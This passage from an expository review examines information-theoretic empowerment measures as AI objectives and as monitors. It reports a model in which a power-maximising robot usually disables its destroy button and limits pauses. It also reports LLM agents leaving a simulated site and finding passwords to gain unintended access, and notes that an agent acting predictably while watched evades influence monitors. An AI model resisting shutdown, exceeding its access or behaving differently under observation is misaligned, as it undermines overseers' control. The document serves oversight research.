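The axioms for time and risk narrow the options less than those for P. They allow three forms for each, including ones that are neutral towards inequality or risk. Heitzig and Potham choose the forms that are averse to inequality and risk because they want the robot to even out power over time and reduce uncertainty.

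The robot doesn't simply take the action with the highest score. It takes action a with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where

Q = −log₂ E[2^(−L(s′))]

and s′ is the next state after a. A lead of 1 bit makes an action 2^β times as likely. This soft maximisation is a precaution against actions that only seem empowering because the robot's model is wrong or the measure has missed something. It has a cost when there are many actions. With β = 1, a robot that has one good action and 1,000 others that each score 5 bits less will pick the good one only about 3 per cent of the time.

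### Asking for confirmation and allowing a pause

Heitzig and Potham work out what a robot with this objective would do in several small models. In one, a person wants either A or B but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers it needs before it acts, and if she contradicts herself, they start again. Each answer takes one step, with a discount rate of 0.99 for her goals. Her goal-attainment capability is 0.89 if the robot acts on her first order, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation, assuming that its objective includes only her present power.

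In another model, a person has d more bits of power when a robot is running than when it isn't. The robot can enable a pause button, both a pause button and a destroy button, or neither. Each working button gives her an extra bit, but she loses the robot's help if she uses one, permanently if she destroys the robot. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button. It will enable the pause button unless she is too likely to use the buttons or depends too much on the robot's help.

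Their proof contains an apparent error that affects how often the robot would accept being paused. It raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the definition of L raises 2 to a power that depends on the number of bits. With the definition as stated and ξ = η = ρ = 1, a robot choosing between the pause button alone and no buttons enables it only if

p < 1/(γ(2^d − 1)),

where p is the chance that she pauses it at each step. If the robot's help is worth 10 bits and γ = 0.99, the limit is about one in 1,000. The paper's own simulation, with the same figures, gives about one in 11. The general conclusion survives, but a very helpful robot would tolerate far fewer pauses than the paper suggests.

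Heitzig and Potham also prove that a robot facing one perfectly rational person does at least as well by committing to its best policy in advance, because she can plan better when she knows how it will respond. They expect, but do not prove, that the robot will follow social norms, since people rely on others to do so, and withhold dangerous tools from people likely to misuse them. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to people, or mislead them about one another when false beliefs would help them coordinate.

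### Objections to the weights

A person's last bit is less protected as the population grows. With ξ = 1, the robot would take that bit if that let two others go from 1 bit each to more than 2 bits each. If everyone starts with 1 bit, ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person against gains to the rest of the world. At that level, P depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

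The weights also depend on how someone lists each person's goals. If the list splits every one of Ann's goals into two variants, each as attainable as the original, her measured empowerment rises by one bit. With ξ = 1, this halves her weight in the sum, although nothing has changed for her.

A more basic problem is that both formulas only add up disempowerment. Every additional person with finite power lowers P, and every additional moment lowers L. Suppose one person always has 1 bit of power, with γ = 0.9 and the other parameters at 1. L is 1 if her future lasts one step, 0.07 if it lasts two and −2.32 if it never ends. To avoid rewarding the robot for cutting the future short, the model has to continue every course of events for the same number of steps and assign 0 bits to people who have died. Heitzig and Potham say that questions about population ethics are likely to arise in very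 large settings, as they do in welfare theory.

Finally, L is the same whether two people take turns or one is permanently privileged. Whether Ann and Ben use the passage on alternate mornings or Ann uses it every morning, one of them has 1 bit each day and the other has 0. P does not depend on which of them has the power, so it is the same every day under both arrangements, and so is L.

An appendix to the paper describes an alternative that combines each person's power over her lifetime before combining across people. Over two mornings that count equally, with ξ = 2 and η = ρ = 1, the sum inside the logarithm is 4.5 if Ann and the other person take turns using the passage and 5 if Ann always has it. Taking turns therefore scores higher, because a lower sum gives a higher score. Heitzig and Potham chose the other order mainly for practical reasons, one being that it gives a figure for humanity's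 power at each moment.

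## Empowerment as a safety measure

Researchers designed most of these measures as objectives, but an overseer can also use them to observe a system without training it on them. The overseer can measure how much influence an AI system has over its surroundings, and how much influence people keep as they come to rely on such systems. These need separate measurements because one can rise without the other falling. If a robot can fetch any of four drinks, it has 2 bits of empowerment, and if it follows orders, the woman it serves also has 2 bits. Both lose those 2 bits if the robot breaks down.

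### Estimating an agent's influence from records

Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment, the influence that an agent exerts under the policy it actually follows, for agents built on language models. Their method, EELMA, first uses a language model to turn each recorded text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then trains two neural networks to recognise which state came later, much as Myers and colleagues do for people. One network receives the situation and the agent's action, and the other receives only the situation. The difference between their scores estimates

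log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ],

where s′ is the later state. The average over all records is the effective empowerment.

Suppose a page appears 90 per cent of the time after a particular click, but only 30 per cent of the time across everything the agent does in that situation. The click then scores log₂(0.9/0.3) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits whenever that page follows.

Working with meanings matters because a direct count would treat "rod B is empty" and "peg B stands bare" as different states. Song and colleagues tested this by rewording the states of two games in many ways. The typical error of direct counting was 0.30 bits in a grid game and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA. However, an appendix reports that EELMA's average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi was 0.03 bits, whereas direct calculation from the original states gave 0.30. That gap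 is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13 bits, so it is unclear how well the method handles varied wording in such puzzles.

The agent's design had a large effect on its effective empowerment in both games. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its previous three responses raised empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Average reward moved in the same direction across these variations. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen2.5 family, but not within Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

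### Influence and success on websites

Song and colleagues then used EELMA to test four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out everyday tasks. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment correlated strongly with average reward (0.83 to 0.94), though each correlation rests on only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation was 0.39. If empowerment and reward were unrelated, 16 pairs would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven.

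The reward is also lower for successes that take more steps, which affects the ranking. The table compares two of the models by the share of tasks they solved.

| Site | Solved by GPT-4o | Solved by o3 | Effective empowerment, GPT-4o | Effective empowerment, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Reddit (forum) | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |
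| Shop | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Shop administration | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |

The slower model, o3, solved more tasks on three of the four sites but had lower effective empowerment on all four. An overseer who used effective empowerment to judge what a model can accomplish would have ranked the two models in the wrong order on those three sites.

Some high scores had nothing to do with the task. On the Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B left the simulation in 43 of 106 runs, mostly for the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it reached raised its empowerment estimate. Song and colleagues count this as a failure of the measure because the agent did not do its job. But someone monitoring an agent's influence would want to detect these exits, and could not distinguish them from competent work by the score alone.

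EELMA failed more plainly on τ-bench, a customer-service test. When agents handled airline bookings, effective empowerment rose with model size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits), as did reward. But on retail orders, where even the best model solved only 7 per cent of tasks, the smaller models had higher effective empowerment. They invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted their influence over those messages as empowerment.

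### Flagging influential actions

Song and colleagues also propose using the estimates to find moments when an agent gains more access than its designers intended. In a modified version of the shop administration site, the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in before it could do anything else. GPT-4o with a memory of one step managed this in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory never did, and neither did GPT-4o without memory in 20 runs.

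Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. Mutual information is never negative, but an estimate of it can be. Most of the evidence comes from passwords. For usernames, the difference could easily be due to chance, perhaps because a username gives no access without the right password.

This result is promising because the method had no information that logging in mattered. But the comparison only separates successful logins from failed ones, and a monitor would also have to separate successful logins from thousands of ordinary clicks, some of which also change a great deal. EELMA also learned what follows a login from records that contained many of them. No such records exist for an action that gives an agent unprecedented access, so the estimate would depend on how well the networks generalise from other actions.

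### Influence the agent has not used

Effective empowerment can be close to zero for an agent that has a lot of influence it doesn't use. Suppose an agent checks invoices, and its password also lets it issue 15 other commands to the payment system, each with a distinct effect. If it only reads invoices, its effective empowerment is 0 bits, although its channel capacity is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If it issues one particular payment command once in every thousand actions, its effective empowerment rises to 0.01 bits. In the WebArena experiments, estimates for the same model and site typically varied by more than 0.01 bits when Song and colleagues repeated the training.

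A low score is weak evidence that an agent could do little, because an agent that behaved predictably while watched would get a low score whatever access it had. To find the agent's capacity, an overseer has to establish what would happen if it took actions it has not taken, for instance by running them in a copy of the system. Song and colleagues calculated the capacity this way for the Tower of Hanoi, where the rules are known. An overseer of a real payment system could at least list the commands that the password permits, which gives an upper limit on the agent's direct control through a single command.

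Neither figure covers indirect influence. Song and colleagues note that their measure leaves out an agent's effect on what other agents believe and decide. An agent that can only send messages might have few commands available and still persuade someone else to make the payment.

### What an action forecloses

An earlier line of safety research measured how a single action changes what is possible afterwards. The aim was to stop an agent from causing damage its designers had forgotten to forbid, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room.

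Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the present state s with a baseline state b, for example the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

(1/N) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0), summed over all N states x,

where R(s, x) is how easily the agent can reach x from s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediately. Suppose the robot can be in four places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes eight states. If we ignore delay, walking across the room costs nothing, because every state is still reachable. Breaking the vase puts four of the eight states out of reach, so it costs 0.5.

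Attainable utility preservation uses goals in place of states. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task, and penalise an action a in proportion to

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|, summed over the auxiliary reward functions i.

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on the i-th reward function after taking that action. Because the penalty uses absolute values, gains increase it as much as losses do. Suppose the agent could achieve 0.5 on each of four auxiliary goals if it waited. Breaking the vase lowers one of these to 0, for a penalty of 0.5. Taking a master key instead raises three of them to 0.9, for a penalty of 1.2. Relative reachability would not penalize taking the key, because it counts only losses.

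Both penalties also respond to some changes that leave empowerment the same. If an action closes eight options and opens eight others, empowerment stays at 3 bits, but relative reachability penalizes the loss of the first eight. However, both penalties measure only what the agent itself can do. A robot that locked everyone else out of a room but kept the key would incur no penalty if it could still reach every state it could reach before.

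Later work made the penalties more practical and revealed a problem with the baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single randomly generated auxiliary reward function in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and found that the agent still completed its task while avoiding many side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed that an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible may stop people from doing irreversible things, such as eating a meal that the agent might later have to serve. Their remedy is to use a default policy as the baseline and ignore future tasks that would have become impossible under it anyway. Turner later developed POWER, which averages over a distribution of reward functions.

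### The satisfaction floor

Measuring how much power people keep requires evidence about their goals as well as the machine's actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proposes a lower bound on goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. An analyst could calculate this bound from a deployed system's records. Unlike the lower bound based on individual power, it allows one course of events to satisfy several goals, and it uses two averages.

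- **Efficacy, P**, is the probability that a person's goal is satisfied within a session.
- **Specificity, K**, is the average number of goals that a session satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them. (A lower number means a more specific result.)

With N equally likely goals, the satisfaction floor is

P log₂ [ P / (K/N) ] + (1 − P) log₂ [ (1 − P) / (1 − K/N) ].

This formula is a relative entropy, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. Suppose an analyst has a record of each person's goal and session, then shuffles the goals so that each session is paired with a random person's goal. A session satisfies its paired goal with probability P before the shuffle and, by chance alone, with probability K/N afterwards. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the original records and the shuffled ones. Checking only whether each goal was satisfied cannot reveal a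 bigger difference than comparing the full records, so the formula never exceeds the mutual information.

Suppose visitors to a library's website each want one of 16 things. They get it in 75 per cent of sessions, and an average session satisfies two of the 16 goals. Chance alone would give 2/16 = 12.5 per cent, and the floor is

0.75 log₂ 6 + 0.25 log₂ (0.25/0.875) ≈ 1.49 bits.

The table shows how the floor changes with the two averages.

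| Website | Efficacy | Goals satisfied per session | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 | 2 | 1.49 bits |
| Less reliable | 0.50 | 2 | 0.60 bits |
| Ignores what visitors do | 0.125 | 2 | 0 bits |
| Satisfies every goal in every session | 1.00 | 16 | 0 bits |
| Always satisfies eight goals, never the visitor's own | 0 | 8 | 1.00 bit |

The last two rows show why an analyst should publish both averages along with the floor. A website that gives everyone everything scores 0, because nothing about the session depends on what the visitor wanted. A website that always withholds what the visitor wants scores 1 bit, because what it withholds still depends on what the visitor wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note this second case and add that comparing P with K/N shows whether people do better or worse than chance.

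They want analysts to use the floor only as a monitor, never as a training signal, because a measurement becomes unreliable when a system is rewarded for it. A website trained to raise the floor could steer visitors towards goals that are easy to satisfy, or influence the labels that record whether a session succeeded. It could even be rewarded for moving from the fourth row of the table to the fifth.

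The monitor needs a record of which goal each visitor pursued and every goal that each session satisfied. The result depends on the list of goals, the accuracy of these labels, and how sessions are divided. If half of all visitors want to renew a book, the analyst also has to reweight the records so that each goal counts equally. The records cover only people who still visit, so if people stop visiting because the website never satisfies their goals, its efficacy rises even though nobody has benefited.

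### Disempowerment without lost options

Efficacy counts a session as a success whenever a person gets what she pursued, even if the system talked her into pursuing it. *Who's in Charge?* starts from this problem and defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered, however few options he has.

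The two approaches can give different results for the same conversation. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that her neighbours are spying on her, then writes a letter accusing them at her request. She could have written any other letter, so her channel capacity is unchanged, and she got what she asked for, so efficacy is 1. The conversation still disempowered her by the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, because it gave her a false belief.

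The study examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest, so the researchers did not have to read them. Because a person's values are seldom clear from a conversation, the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe.

- **Severe potential to distort beliefs** occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, for example when the chatbot confirmed that someone was the target of a conspiracy.
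- **Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions** was rarer, but each occurred in more than 0.01 per cent of conversations.
- **Signs of actual harm** were also rare. People adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. The study found no signs of actual harm to value judgements.

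About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, partly because the people who leave ratings may have changed.

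The rates are rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a "moderate" conversation "severe" would still count as agreement. Because severe cases are so rare, wrongly rating even one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The study may also have missed actual harm, because it could detect harm only when it showed up in the same conversation, and people who have adopted a false belief rarely notice. Users even rated conversations with signs of adopted false beliefs higher than average, while they rated those in which people acted against their values lower.

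### What a score has to state

The usage study and the satisfaction floor use different definitions, so their numbers cannot be compared. Two empowerment scores can be just as hard to compare, even when both are in bits. Written out in full, an average score is

Σ p(c) max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; f(Sₙ) | c), summed over the situations c,

where f sorts later states into the outcomes that count as different. Anyone who reports the result has chosen the horizon n, the categories f and the probabilities p(c). They have also made an assumption about what other agents will do, because this affects which states follow from each action. Measures based on goals require a list of goals as well.

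Suppose an agent controls a building's heating and each hour chooses one of four levels, which raise the temperature by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. Its empowerment over one hour is 2 bits if the boiler works, nothing interferes and the four resulting temperatures can be told apart. Each row of the table changes one part of this setup.

| What changes | New assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Three hours, with ten possible temperatures | 3.32 bits |
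| Outcome categories | Only "too cold" and "warm enough" count | 1 bit |
| Distribution of situations | The boiler is broken on half of all days | 1 bit |
| Other agents' policies | A caretaker always resets the heating to the same level | 0 bits |
| The agent's own policy | Effective empowerment of an agent that always picks the same level | 0 bits |
| Goals | Individual power, with "too cold" and "warm enough" as the only goals | 1 bit |

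A report that an AI system has 2 bits of empowerment therefore can't be interpreted without these details and, for continuous outcomes, the amount of noise. A claim that an action reduced someone's empowerment also needs a baseline. In the bystander study, for instance, the baseline was an assistant that acted at random, so failing to help could count as a loss.

### From the test to deployment

The distribution of situations is the hardest of these to get right in advance, because a test has to stand in for places where nobody has yet used the system. Suppose an assistant has 1 bit of empowerment in most situations, but 10 bits whenever an administrator's password is within its reach. In the developer's test, this happens in 1 per cent of situations, so the average is

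0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 bits.

A rival assistant has 2 bits of empowerment in every situation, so a cautious customer picks the first assistant, which scored lower in the test. The customer's employees leave passwords in shared documents, and one is within reach in 30 per cent of situations. Across all situations in the customer's offices, the first assistant averages 3.7 bits, while the rival still has 2. The test was accurate for the situations it contained, but the first assistant has the higher average whenever a password is within reach in more than one situation in nine.

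Publishing the figure for each kind of situation would have warned the customer, who could then have averaged the figures using the frequencies in her own offices. But those frequencies also depend on the assistant. In the login experiment, GPT-4o got into the administration pages in three quarters of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in none, although both started in the same place. If an update made the first assistant as good as GPT-4o at finding passwords, so that it had one in three quarters of situations, its average would rise to 7.75 bits even if the customer's offices and what each password allows stayed the same.
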